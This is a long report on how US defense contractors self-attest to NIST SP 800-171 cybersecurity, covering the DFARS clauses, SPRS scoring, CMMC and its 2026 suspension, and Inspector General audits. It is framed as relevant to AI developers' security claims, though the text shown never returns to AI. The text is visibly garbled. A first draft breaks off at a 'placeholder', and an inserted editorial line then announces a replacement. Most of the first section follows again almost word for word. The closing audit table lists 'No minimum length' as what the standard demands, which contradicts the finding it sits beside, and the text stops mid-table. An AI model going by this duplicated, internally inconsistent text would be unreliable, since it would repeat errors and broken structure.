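# Self-attested cybersecurity among US defense contractors: what checks found, and what it means for AI developers' security claims

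## How defense contractors came to certify their own cybersecurity

In US defense contracting, self-attestation is a company's own statement, without an outside check, that it meets the government's cybersecurity requirements. The Defense Department buys goods and services from about 200,000 private companies, which often keep sensitive government information on their own computers. Since 31 December 2017 they have had to protect that information to a federal standard, and for years the department mostly took their word that they did. Auditors and government assessors later checked these claims, and their findings are also relevant to advanced AI, because developers of AI models state their own level of security too.

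### The information and the clause

The information at issue is controlled unclassified information, or CUI. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, gives the legal definition of CUI as unclassified information that the government, or a company on its behalf, creates or possesses, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. In defense work, much of it is technical, such as engineering drawings, specifications, technical reports and source code.

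CUI is on contractors' networks because they do the work there. A company cannot machine a part without the drawing, and it produces more CUI as it works. It may then pass some of this information to subcontractors, who pass some of it on in turn.

The department protects this information through contract clause 252.204-7012 of the DFARS, its supplement to the general federal purchasing rules. The clause goes into all the department's contracts except those solely for off-the-shelf products, but its security requirements for CUI apply only when CUI is on the contractor's own system. The final version of the clause, published in the Federal Register (2016), uses the term "covered defense information" and defines it to include every category of CUI.

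A contractor under the clause has three main duties. It must provide "adequate security", which means meeting at least the requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It must report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it. And it must include the same clause in its contract with any subcontractor that will handle CUI. A contractor that hires an outside IT firm is still responsible for these duties.

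An earlier version of the clause, from November 2013, used a table of controls selected from the catalog for the government's own systems. When the department moved to NIST SP 800-171, industry representatives asked for more time. In response, the department gave contractors until 31 December 2017 in its second interim rule on the subject, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation*.

NIST SP 800-171 has 110 requirements, and most of them are not exotic. The Defense Department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) regarding the implementation of DFARS Subpart 204.73* (2020) explains many of them in plain terms. A contractor must:

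- let only authorized users onto the system, without which the other access controls are worth little;
- ask for a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a one-time code or a fingerprint, when someone logs in over the network;
- control the use of USB drives and other removable media, which could otherwise carry off CUI in bulk;
- encrypt any CUI on phones and other mobile devices.

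The department left much of the detail to contractors. It did not specify, for instance, how often a company had to reassess its controls or how long it had to wait before reusing an old user identifier. It granted no waivers, but a company could ask the department's chief information officer to accept that a requirement did not apply or that another measure was equally effective. Even a careful and honest company therefore had to use judgment in deciding whether it met the standard.

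### What a signature meant after 2017

Under the official position, a contractor could sign in January 2018 without having all 110 requirements in place, because of two documents that NIST SP 800-171 itself requires. The first is the system security plan, in which the company describes its system and how it meets each requirement. The second is the plan of action, which lists the requirements the company does not yet meet and how and when it will meet them.

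In September 2017, three months before the deadline, the department's director of procurement policy, Shay Assad, sent guidance to acquisition staff. *DoD Issues Guidance Implementation DFARS Cyber Rule* (2017), a post on the procurement law blog Inside Government Contracts, reported that the memo explained how a contractor could use a system security plan to document its implementation of the standard. A legal newsletter, *As Deadline for Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance Looms DOD Acknowledges Industry Gaps*, quoted the key passage, which said that to document implementation by the deadline, companies should have a system security plan and plans of action for any requirements still unmet. The newsletter interpreted this as an implicit acknowledgment that some contractors would not have compliant systems in time.

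Other lawyers read the memo in much the same way. Pillsbury's *Cybersecurity DFARS Reinterpreted* cited it as authority that the two documents could fulfill the requirements. Inside Government Contracts' *DoD Issues Final Guidance for Assessing Contractor Compliance with NIST SP 800-171* (2018) reported that the department had interpreted "implementation" as having both documents complete. Cassidy and Meade's (2018) *DFARS Cyber Rule Considerations for Contractors in 2018* was more careful. It said that a contractor had "implemented" the standard if its documents accurately described its gaps and its plan to close them, but that whether it was providing "adequate security", which the clause also requires, would have to be decided separately.

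The department's own FAQs support the lenient reading, which lawyers who advise contractors have an obvious reason to favor. In the July 2020 revision, the department wrote that a contractor self-attests to compliance by signing the contract, and that compliance allows for "planned implementation of some requirements" if the two documents record it. Government assessors used the same definition. Mason and Salmon's briefing *Defense Industrial Base Controlled Unclassified Information Protection and Cybersecurity Assessment Lessons Learned*, with figures up to June 2020, counted a company as compliant if it had implemented the requirements or had a plan of action with an expected completion date.

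For example, a company that had no second login factor at the end of 2017 could write a plan to install one by the following summer, sign a contract, receive CUI, and truthfully say that it had implemented NIST SP 800-171 in the department's sense. It could not truthfully say so if it had no plan of action, or if its security plan described a login system it did not have. A missing control found in a later audit therefore does not by itself show that a contractor made a false statement, because that depends on what the contractor had written down about the control.

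When contractors asked how long a "temporary deficiency" could last, the department replied that there was no standard duration and that it depended on what was reasonable. Contractors did not have to send either document to the government unless the solicitation or contract asked for it. A program office could go beyond the clause by requiring bidders to list their unmet requirements or to meet all 110 at the time of award.

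In *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), the notice of a new interim rule, the Defense Department conceded that its existing rules let contractors hold CUI without implementing all 110 requirements and without any enforceable timeline for closing the gaps.

### Who could check, before and after November 2020

Before the new rule took effect on 30 November 2020, nobody was responsible for verifying a contractor's security before the department awarded it a contract. The department would not certify companies itself and did not recognize certificates from private assessors. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which administers contracts after award, confirmed that a system security plan existed but did not compare it with the 110 requirements. Prime contractors could examine their subcontractors by whatever means they normally used. Contracting officers had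 the ordinary remedies for breach of contract, from withholding payment to termination, but no instructions to use any particular one.

The department did some checking after it awarded contracts. Its Inspector General, an internal watchdog, could audit contractors, and in June 2019 DCMA's new Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) began to assess them. Mason and Salmon, who worked there, described a typical visit as an opening briefing on Monday, three days of interviews, document review and testing, and a closing briefing on Friday. The center completed 16 assessments in its pilot year.

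The interim rule of September 2020 added two items to contracts. Under DFARS 252.204-7019, a company that has to implement NIST SP 800-171 must have an assessment no more than three years old on record to be considered for award. The record is a score in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), a department database. A score of 110 means the company meets every requirement, and each unmet requirement lowers the score, which can fall below zero. Under DFARS 252.204-7020, the contractor must give the government access to its facilities, systems and staff if the department decides to assess it more closely, and must make sure that subcontractors handling CUI also have scores on record.

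An assessment can be of three kinds, which the department's FAQs distinguish by who does the work and how much they see.

| Assessment | Who carries it out | What they examine | Department's confidence in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The contractor | Its own system security plan | Low |
| Medium | Trained government staff | The plan's account of how the company meets each requirement | Medium |
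| High | Trained government staff | The plan, plus evidence such as recent scan results, system inventories and live demonstrations | High |

In a Medium assessment, the assessor mostly reads what the contractor has written, so a contractor with a badly run network may do quite well if its plan is well drafted. In a High assessment, the contractor has to show, for example, that its second login factor works. A High assessment can take place remotely, but the department warned that a remote assessment would not cover all the requirements.

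For the great majority of companies, the new duty meant a Basic assessment. The department estimated that calculating the score would take thirty minutes and submitting it another fifteen, assuming the company already knew which requirements it had not met. The submission had six fields, including the total score and the date the company expected to reach 110, and included no evidence. There was no passing mark, and the contracting officer only had to confirm that a current assessment was on record.

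Even so, the department could now see a score for each contractor, the contractor had committed itself to that score, and government assessors had a contractual right to test it. Assessors would seldom use that right. The department expected to carry out about 200 Medium and 110 High assessments a year, and said it could not visit some 220,000 contractors every three years.

Older contracts stayed outside the rule altogether. It covered contracts and orders awarded after 30 November 2020, and existing contracts only if a later modification extended them. The DoD Inspector General placeholder

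The draft above broke off at a faulty source marker. The complete section follows and replaces it.

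## How defense contractors came to certify their own cybersecurity

In US defense contracting, self-attestation is a company's own statement, without an outside check, that it meets the government's cybersecurity requirements. The Defense Department buys goods and services from about 200,000 private companies, which often keep sensitive government information on their own computers. Since 31 December 2017 they have had to protect that information to a federal standard, and for years the department mostly took their word that they did. Auditors and government assessors later checked, and their findings are also relevant to developers of advanced AI models, who likewise state their own level of security.

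### The information and the clause

The information at issue is controlled unclassified information (CUI). GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the office that audits federal programs for Congress, gives the legal definition. CUI is unclassified information that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. In defense work, much of it is technical, such as engineering drawings, specifications, technical reports and source code.

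Contractors have CUI on their networks because they do the work there. A company cannot machine a part without the drawing, and it produces more CUI as it works. It may then pass some of this information to subcontractors, who pass some of it on to their own subcontractors.

The department protects this information through a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012 (the DFARS is the department's supplement to the general federal purchasing rules). The clause goes into all its contracts except those solely for off-the-shelf products, but the security requirements for CUI apply only when CUI is on the contractor's own system. In the final version of the clause, published in the Federal Register (2016), the department defined "covered defense information" to include every category of CUI.

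A contractor under the clause must provide "adequate security", which means meeting at least the requirements of National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) SP 800-171. It must report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it, and include the same clause in its contract with any subcontractor that will handle CUI. A contractor that hires an outside IT firm is still responsible for meeting these requirements.

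An earlier version of the clause, from November 2013, used a table of controls from the catalog for the government's own systems. When the department moved to NIST SP 800-171, industry representatives asked for more time to comply. The department agreed in its second interim rule on the subject, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation*, and set a deadline of 31 December 2017.

NIST SP 800-171 has 110 requirements, and most of them are not exotic. The Defense Department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) regarding the implementation of DFARS Subpart 204.73* (2020) explains many of them in plain terms. A contractor must:

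- let only authorized users onto the system, without which the other access controls are worth little;
- ask for a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a one-time code or a fingerprint, when someone logs in over the network;
- control the use of USB drives and other removable media, which could otherwise carry off CUI in bulk;
- encrypt any CUI on phones and other mobile devices.

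The department left much of the detail to contractors. For instance, it did not specify how often a company must reassess its controls or how long it must wait before reusing an old user identifier. It granted no waivers, but a company could ask the department's chief information officer to accept that a requirement did not apply or that another measure was equally effective. Even a careful and honest company therefore had to use judgment in deciding whether it met the standard.

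### What a signature meant after 2017

Under the official position, a contractor could sign in January 2018 without having all 110 requirements in place, because of two documents that NIST SP 800-171 itself requires. In the system security plan, the company describes its system and how it meets each requirement. In the plan of action, it lists the requirements it does not yet meet, and how and when it will meet them.

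In September 2017, three months before the deadline, the department's director of procurement policy, Shay Assad, sent guidance to acquisition staff. *DoD Issues Guidance Implementation DFARS Cyber Rule* (2017), from the procurement law blog Inside Government Contracts, reported that the memo explained how a contractor could use a system security plan to document its implementation of the standard. A legal newsletter, *As Deadline for Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance Looms DOD Acknowledges Industry Gaps*, quoted the memo's statement that, to document implementation by the deadline, companies should have a system security plan and plans of action for any requirements still unmet. It read this as an implicit acknowledgment that some contractors would not have compliant systems in time.

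Other lawyers read the memo similarly. Pillsbury's *Cybersecurity DFARS Reinterpreted* cited it as authority that the two documents could fulfill the requirements. Inside Government Contracts' *DoD Issues Final Guidance for Assessing Contractor Compliance with NIST SP 800-171* (2018) reported that the department had interpreted "implementation" as having both documents complete. *DFARS Cyber Rule Considerations for Contractors in 2018* (Cassidy and Meade, 2018) was more careful. It said that a contractor had "implemented" the standard if its documents accurately described its gaps and its plan to close them, but that someone would still have to decide separately whether the contractor was providing the "adequate security" that the clause also demands.

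The department itself supported the lenient reading that lawyers who advise contractors have an obvious reason to favor. In the July 2020 revision of its FAQs, it wrote that a contractor self-attests to compliance by signing the contract, and that compliance allows for "planned implementation of some requirements" if the two documents record it. Government assessors used the same definition. In *Defense Industrial Base Controlled Unclassified Information Protection and Cybersecurity Assessment Lessons Learned*, a briefing with figures up to June 2020, Mason and Salmon counted a company as compliant if it had implemented the requirements or had a plan of action with an expected completion date.

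For example, a company that had no second login factor at the end of 2017 could write a plan to install one by the following summer, sign a contract, receive CUI, and truthfully say that it had implemented NIST SP 800-171 in the department's sense. The statement would have been false if the company had no plan of action, or if its security plan described a login system it did not have. So when auditors later found a control missing, that did not by itself show that the contractor had made a false statement. It also depended on what the contractor had written about that control.

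The arrangement also set no time limit on a "temporary deficiency". The department said there was no standard duration and that it depended on what was reasonable. A contractor did not have to send either document to the government unless the solicitation or contract asked for it. A program office could go beyond the clause by making bidders list their unmet requirements or by insisting that they meet all 110 at the time of award.

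The Defense Department conceded in its notice of a new interim rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), that its existing rules let contractors hold CUI without having implemented all 110 requirements and without any enforceable timeline for closing the gaps.

### Who could check, before and after November 2020

Before the new rule took effect on 30 November 2020, the clause did not assign anyone to verify a contractor's security before an award. The department did not certify companies or recognize certificates from private assessors. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which administers contracts after award, confirmed that a system security plan existed but did not compare the plan with the 110 requirements. Prime contractors could examine their subcontractors by their usual means. Contracting officers could use the ordinary remedies for breach of contract,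 from withholding payment to termination, but were not told to use any particular one.

The department did some checking after awarding contracts. Its Inspector General, an internal watchdog, could audit contractors, and in June 2019 DCMA's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) began assessing them. Mason and Salmon, who worked there, described a typical visit as an opening briefing on Monday, three days of interviews, document review and testing, and a closing briefing on Friday. The center completed 16 assessments in its pilot year.

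The interim rule of September 2020 added DFARS 252.204-7019 and 252.204-7020 to contracts. Under the first, a company that has to implement NIST SP 800-171 must have an assessment from the past three years on record to be considered for award. The record is a score in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), a department database. A score of 110 means that the company meets every requirement, and unmet requirements lower the score, which can fall below zero. Under the second, the contractor must give the government access to its facilities, systems and staff if the department decides to assess it more closely. It must also make sure that subcontractors handling CUI have scores on record.

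An assessment can be of three kinds, which the department's FAQs distinguish by who does the work and how much they see.

| Assessment | Who carries it out | What they examine | Department's confidence in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The contractor | Its own system security plan | Low |
| Medium | Trained government staff | The plan's account of how the company meets each requirement | Medium |
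| High | Trained government staff | The plan, plus evidence such as recent scan results, system inventories and live demonstrations | High |

In a Medium assessment, the assessor mostly reads what the contractor has written, so a contractor with a badly run network may still do quite well if its plan is well drafted. In a High assessment, the contractor may have to show that the second login factor works. A High assessment can also be done remotely, but the department warned that a remote one would not cover all the requirements.

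The great majority of companies had to complete only a Basic assessment. The department estimated that calculating the score would take thirty minutes and submitting it another fifteen, assuming the company already knew which requirements it had not met. Companies submitted six fields, including the total score and the date they expected to reach 110, but no evidence. There was no passing score, and the contracting officer only had to confirm that a current assessment was on record.

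The change still gave the department a score for each contractor, committed the contractor to that score, and gave government assessors a contractual right to come and test it. But the department expected to carry out only about 200 Medium and 110 High assessments a year, and acknowledged that it could not visit some 220,000 contractors every three years.

Older contracts stayed outside the rule unless a later modification extended them. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) recommended that contracting officers also assess contractors with such contracts. The department's head of contracting policy objected that this would require new rulemaking and negotiation, at great expense. The Inspector General replied that contracting officers already had the authority, and listed the matter as unresolved.

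### CMMC

The same interim rule launched the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which was meant to replace self-attestation with outside assessment. The first version had five levels. Contractors would hire private firms known as C3PAOs to assess them at every level, and a plan of action would no longer count as compliance. Contractors, especially small businesses, objected to the complexity and cost, and in November 2021 the department announced a simpler program. It finalized that version, with three levels, in October 2024.

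Level 1 is for companies that handle only federal contract information, which is less sensitive than CUI and covers most non-public information under a government contract. These companies assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 is for companies that handle CUI, and they must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. Some of them may assess themselves every three years, but GAO notes that those with defense-related CUI, such as controlled technical information, must have a C3PAO do the assessment. Level 3 is for companies that handle the most critical CUI. It adds 24 requirements to protect against the most capable attackers, and only DIBCAC can assess it. At all three levels, companies must also affirm each year that they still comply.

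CMMC still allows plans of action, but with tighter limits. According to *About CMMC*, the program's official page from the Department of War (a name the government now also uses for the Defense Department), a company may not use a plan of action at Level 1 and must close one within 180 days at Level 2. These rules are considerably stricter for contractors that used to set their own deadlines, even where no outsider checks compliance.

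Phase 1 of CMMC began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. The department has suspended Phase 2, which was due to begin a year later.

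## Three views of self-attestation

On 13 July 2026, the Defense Department suspended Phase 2 of CMMC, four months before it was due to begin. Phase 2 would have required many contractors that handle CUI to pass an assessment by a C3PAO before they could win a contract. Without it, they can continue to assess themselves.

The suspension forced people to take a position on self-attestation. The Cyber AB, which accredits the C3PAOs, holds that nothing can replace outside verification. The department's leaders and the Small Business Administration (SBA) hold that certification costs more than it is worth and drives small firms out of defense work. A middle position is that self-assessment can work if contractors have to produce evidence, the government checks some of them, and those that misstate their security are penalized. Nearly everyone in the argument has money or institutional standing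 at stake.

### The suspension and what followed

The department acted through two memoranda, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). In one, chief information officer Kirsten Davies ordered the suspension and gave a new CMMC Reform Task Force 60 days to review the program. In the other, the under secretary for acquisition, Michael Duffey, told contracting officers how to carry out the suspension. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), they had to remove C3PAO assessments from open solicitations "as soon as practicable" and from existing contracts at the next option or scheduled modification. The same instruction covered DIBCAC's Level 3 assessments.

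Contractors' underlying duties did not change, and the department said it would still carry out some assessments itself. On 3 September John Tenaglia, the official in charge of contracting policy, formalized the suspension with a class deviation, an order to depart from the normal acquisition rules for a class of contracts. It directed contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements and keep the other requirements, MeriTalk reported.

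Meanwhile the task force was collecting opinions through a request for information from the department, which had seven questions and a deadline of 14 August. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) reported that the request's stated purpose was to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens on small, medium, and non-traditional companies". The department asked which controls reduced risk, which created expense for little benefit, and what reforms would cut costs without weakening protection. It did not ask how accurate contractors' self-assessments had been. The closest question was about what made self-assessments hard to verify and report, and whether companies did them only for compliance purposes.

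At a conference on 9 September, Davies said that the department had received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and that more than half favored pausing CMMC and seeking some level of reform. This is limited support for self-attestation, because the respondents chose to reply to a request that invited them to list their burdens, and a company can want a pause and a cheaper program while still wanting someone to check its competitors.

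The task force missed its original 60-day deadline of 11 September, and the compliance vendor Secureframe (2026) said the final report was expected in late September or early October. On 27 October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post from the cybersecurity firm Hive Systems, summarized that article and one from the day before. Some steps would clarify the existing rules by giving assessors more consistent guidance, marking CUI better and explaining more plainly which systems need protection. Others would take longer, such as giving credit for work done under other security frameworks, changing the deadlines for closing certain gaps, and moving to the newer Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower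 form. Hive Systems stressed that these were options and that the department had not approved them or set a new date.

At a hearing of the House Small Business Subcommittee on Contracting and Infrastructure on 18 November, small contractors complained mainly about how data is marked, MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reported. When the department or a prime contractor labels a whole package of data as CUI, the recipient has to secure all of it, along with every system that handles it, even if only a small part is sensitive. Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, testified that the task force had itself concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

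Allison Giddens, co-owner of the Georgia manufacturer Win-Tech, explained why a contractor cannot easily solve this by sharing less. Her company sends parts out for specialized work such as heat treatment, and the supplier needs the engineering drawing. Blacking out the sensitive portions would remove details the supplier needs. She asked for accurate marking at the source and a way for subcontractors to get an answer from the government by a set deadline.

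The pause was still in force at the time of the hearing, but it has not ended the demand for certificates, because prime contractors can ask for them on their own. Redspin, a firm that sells CMMC services, surveyed defense contractors in the summer of 2026. According to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, 78.2% of respondents were still working toward certification or already had a Level 2 certificate, and only 23.3% of the prime contractors said they were relaxing their demands on subcontractors. Redspin has an interest in these numbers, and companies that have invested in CMMC may be more likely to answer the survey.

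### The case that self-attestation has failed

The Cyber AB stated this view most directly in its reply to the department, *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026). It wrote that "there is absolutely no substitute for third-party verification" and called self-assessment and self-attestation a "failed methodology" that the defense industry had already tried.

The Cyber AB argued that the department has three options, since it cannot stop buying from industry or let its suppliers neglect CUI. The department can rely on what contractors report about themselves, inspect them with its own staff, or require certificates from accredited private assessors. The Cyber AB wrote that the department had empirical evidence that self-reporting had failed, even though contractors risked prosecution under the False Claims Act, the law against knowingly billing the government on false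 terms. It praised DIBCAC's work but considered a government inspection force large enough for the whole industry infeasible, which left private certification as the remaining option.

The Cyber AB did not present the evidence it referred to, so this step depends on the audits and government assessments themselves. It did describe its own experience. Its contract with the department requires it to meet NIST SP 800-171, and it had to assess itself before DIBCAC examined it. It conceded that, despite its best efforts, its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail" of the practice assessment it later paid for and of DIBCAC's official one.

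Its explanation does not depend on anyone lying. In most companies, the people who assess the network also run it, and they report to managers who may read every gap as a sign of poor work. An IT manager who scores a half-finished control as complete may just be giving herself the benefit of the doubt. The admission is embarrassing for an organization that oversees assessors, but it also helps the Cyber AB's case, and it reflects only one organization's experience.

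In response to the objection that small firms cannot afford all this, the Cyber AB said that about 80% of C3PAOs are small businesses themselves and have largely met the same requirements without complaint. It also pointed to about 2,000 contractors that had earned Level 2 certificates since early 2025. But C3PAOs are a poor guide to what a machine shop can manage, because they are cybersecurity companies with the necessary skills in-house and a business reason to pass. The certified contractors are better evidence that the requirements can be met, but the first to get certified were probably those that found it easiest.

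The Cyber AB has a very large stake in the outcome. It is the only body that accredits CMMC assessors, and it works under a contract with the department. More than 110 C3PAOs and over 1,100 certified assessors depend on demand for certificates, and the Cyber AB warned that this market would probably not survive another long wait for new rules. But it also proposed changes to the program, such as smaller assessment teams and partial rather than complete reassessments after a company changes its network.

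Others with less at stake have reached similar conclusions. Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, wrote in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this was not the moment to loosen the standard. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) accepted that self-assessments have a place but distinguished them from independent ones because the government needs confidence that contractors are protecting its information. Jerry McGinn and Oliver Buntin of CSIS, a Washington think tank, sympathized with small firms in *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, but wrote that a company's size does not reduce the damage when someone steals weapons data from it.

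Some contractors also agree. Secureframe reported that the Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, told the department that the solution was "to improve execution, not to postpone or weaken the requirements". This support carries some weight because contractors would have to pay for the assessments, although those that have already paid have a reason to want their competitors to pay too.

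### The case that certification costs too much

Davies made the official case against the current program in July. In her memorandum, quoted in Ramish and Prince's (2026) *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, she called it "structurally incompatible" with the department's need to expand its industrial base rapidly. In Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, an official news story, she spoke of "prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens, especially to small businesses". Duffey referred to "paralyzing costs", and SBA administrator Kelly Loeffler called CMMC an "untenable barrier".

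The strongest form of this argument is about defense as well as money. Much of the cost of certification is the same whether a company has one defense contract or fifty, so it falls hardest on small firms. A newcomer has to pay before it can compete, while established contractors with compliant networks have already paid. If enough small firms decide defense work is not worth it, the department loses suppliers it may not be able to replace. On this view, protecting the design of a part is of little use if nobody will make it. Giddens told the House subcommittee that if her specialist suppliers could not meet the requirements, "we risk losing essential manufacturing capabilities".

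Lattie testified that SmartCert, with only five people, had received a quote of almost $200,000. That price covered preparation, the assessor's fee for Level 2 and any repairs the company needed in order to pass. The SBA estimates the total cost for a small business at nearly $600,000.

Figures like these combine the cost of meeting NIST SP 800-171 with the cost of proving that a company meets it. Contractors that handle CUI have been required to meet the standard since the end of 2017. McGinn and Buntin noted that some critics of CMMC conflate the two costs, and that bringing a deficient network up to standard can cost more than the assessment. Suppose that half of Lattie's quote was for new equipment and repairs. If the company handles CUI, the suspension does not excuse it from that spending, which it can avoid only by leaving its network below the standard it has agreed to meet.

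Responses to the department's own request point the same way. Hive Systems, drawing on Federal News Network, wrote that internal summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. It said respondents frequently complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect. Some cited the price of outside assessment, but contractors would still face most of the other problems if they assessed themselves honestly.

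Some firms do face costs that they should not have to bear. McGinn and Buntin described prime contractors that demand Level 2 from subcontractors whose work does not currently involve CUI, in case it does later. This burdens the subcontractors and brings little security, which is a reason to narrow who needs certification. But it has little bearing on whether a firm that does hold CUI should be able to certify itself. Lattie drew this distinction in his testimony when he said, "The answer is not to lower the bar; the threat is real," and asked the department to aim its requirements at the information that matters.

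In July, Davies objected to the price of checking contractors' self-assessments, but she did not claim that the assessments were accurate. In September, she also objected to the value of compliance itself. The Cyber AB relayed five reasons from her office to the C3PAOs. According to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*, the reasons included undefined CUI, outdated standards and too much focus on compliance. A person could accept all of these reasons and still think that self-attestation had failed.

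The parties on this side have interests too. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has instructed the department's leaders to buy faster and bring in new suppliers, and they will hear about a delayed program sooner than about a stolen drawing. The SBA exists to help small businesses. *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), published by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, describes the coalition as an association of firms that sell commercial products and services to the government, with over $170 billion in such sales in fiscal year 2025. Those firms have a direct stake in the cost of compliance.

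### The case for self-assessment with checks and penalties

The Cyber AB's argument by elimination leaves out combinations of approaches. A government can let everyone report for themselves, inspect a fraction of them and punish those who misreport, roughly as many countries do with income tax. Under the department's similar arrangement during the pause, contractors assess themselves, the government examines a selection of them against NIST SP 800-171, and the Justice Department can still sue.

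Whether this keeps contractors honest depends on the chance of discovery and the size of the penalty. Suppose a company could save $500,000 by not meeting the standard but would lose $5 million if the government found out. Financially, it gains by misreporting unless the chance of discovery is above 10%. In 2020 the department planned about 310 Medium and High assessments a year for some 220,000 contractors, enough to reach fewer than one in 200 over three years. Even if only a quarter of those contractors held CUI, the chance of an assessment over that period would be under 2%. That would not deter a company that considered only the money. The department would have to do many more assessments, choose its targets well, or discover misreporting in some other way, such as from an employee who reports the company.

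The penalties, at least, have continued. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a settlement with the aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which the Justice Department announced on 3 November 2026. The government alleged that the companies lacked proper system security plans for long stretches between January 2018 and October 2024, had not fully implemented required controls, and had submitted inaccurate assessments. It did not have to allege that anyone had broken into their networks, so a contractor can owe millions of dollars for a false statement about its security even if no harm results.

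The same case can support the Cyber AB's view. If the allegations are right, two companies working for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA misstated their security for almost seven years while the False Claims Act was in force. Defenders of checked self-assessment can answer that very few contractors expected an inspection in those years, so the industry has only tried self-attestation with a remote chance of prosecution and without frequent checks. That is a fair reply, but it means their preferred system has no long record in defense contracting.

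Under the other part of the proposal, a contractor could have to submit its Basic score with evidence that is harder to invent, such as vulnerability scans or a live feed from its network monitoring software. The Cyber AB itself suggested lighter assessment for companies that can demonstrate continuous monitoring, reasoning that a company's security depends on what it does every day between assessments. If the technology is good enough, self-assessment becomes more like outside verification, since the company still reports on itself but a government reviewer can see much of what an assessor would.

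Companies that sell such technology would benefit. PreVeil, which provides encrypted email and file storage to more than 3,000 small and medium defense contractors, sent the task force a package of reforms and offered to pilot any part of it with DIBCAC. PreVeil does well whenever contractors have to protect CUI and can show that they do, whether or not a C3PAO is involved. Its proposals may be good, but a contractor or an official should want to see pilot results before adopting them.

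### Where the views part

The disagreement is partly about how far contractors' claims were from the truth. A corrected score and a firm deadline might be enough if most companies were missing a few controls and had honest plans to install them. But if many were claiming near-perfect scores for networks that lacked basic protections, the department had been sharing sensitive information based on scores that meant very little. The main evidence comes from the Inspector General's audits and DIBCAC's assessments, both of which found serious shortfalls among the companies they examined.

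The right remedy depends as much on why contractors fell short as on how far they fell short. A contractor that misread a requirement needs clearer guidance, and more frequent threats of prosecution would mostly frighten it. One that understood the requirement but put off the expense because nobody was checking would respond to spot checks. One that lied might also mislead an assessor, at least about things the assessor cannot test in a few days. The Cyber AB's account of its own self-assessments fits none of these cases exactly, since its staff were trying to be accurate and still missed things.

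One can also agree that self-attestation failed but doubt that a C3PAO would do better. The company being assessed hires the C3PAO and can choose a different one next time. The Cyber AB relies on accreditation under an international standard and on a code of conduct to keep assessors honest. A certificate also describes the network as it was during the assessment, and the company may change the network the next month. Davies raised this as an objection to CMMC, and the Cyber AB raised it as a reason to reform the program.

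Finally, an accurate score is useful only if meeting the standard keeps attackers out. The Cyber AB told the department that a second login factor, limits on each user's access, monitoring and prompt patching had given it the most protection, and that much of the required documentation had cost more than it was worth. If that is generally true, two companies with the same score could differ greatly in how easy they are to break into, and the department could not tell from their scores which was more secure, even if both had attested honestly.

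## What the Inspector General found on contractors' networks

In June 2018, six months after the deadline for meeting NIST SP 800-171, the Secretary of Defense asked the department's Inspector General to audit how contractors protected CUI. Auditors spent almost a year visiting contractors, testing their controls, comparing network scans taken months apart, and asking staff why particular protections were missing. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) reported security weaknesses at all ten contractors it covered.

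The Inspector General had already warned the department in a March 2018 audit of seven contractors that held technical information about ballistic missile defense. None of the seven had consistently applied the required controls on their unclassified networks. On classified networks, three contractors had not found and fixed vulnerabilities, and two had not assessed the risks to their systems.

### How the auditors chose the contractors

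For the 2019 audit, the auditors began with 48,663 open contracts, nearly all worth more than $1 million, held by 12,075 contractors. They asked the contracting offices which contracts required the contractor to keep CUI on its own systems, put those contracts in random order, and took the first contractor under each part of the department. The resulting sample was 26 contractors according to the main text and 24 according to the sampling appendix.

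Seventeen of the 26 then dropped out. Some of their contracts had expired, some did not involve CUI, and some contractors kept CUI only on government equipment. The contracting offices had supposedly just ruled out the last two problems, so the dropouts are evidence that the department did not know where its information was.

That left nine contractors. The auditors added a tenth from the 2018 audit to see whether it had fixed its earlier weaknesses. They labeled the ten Contractors A through J to protect their identities, with the added company as Contractor H. Contractor C also used government equipment, so the auditors looked only at a security incident there and tested controls at the other nine.

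### What was missing

The table gives the audit's count for each weakness, along with what NIST SP 800-171 demands.

| Weakness | Contractors | What the standard demands |
|---|---|---|
| No multifactor authentication on some or all workstations | 7 (9 at first) | Multifactor authentication for network access |
| Passwords too short | 7 | No minimum length |
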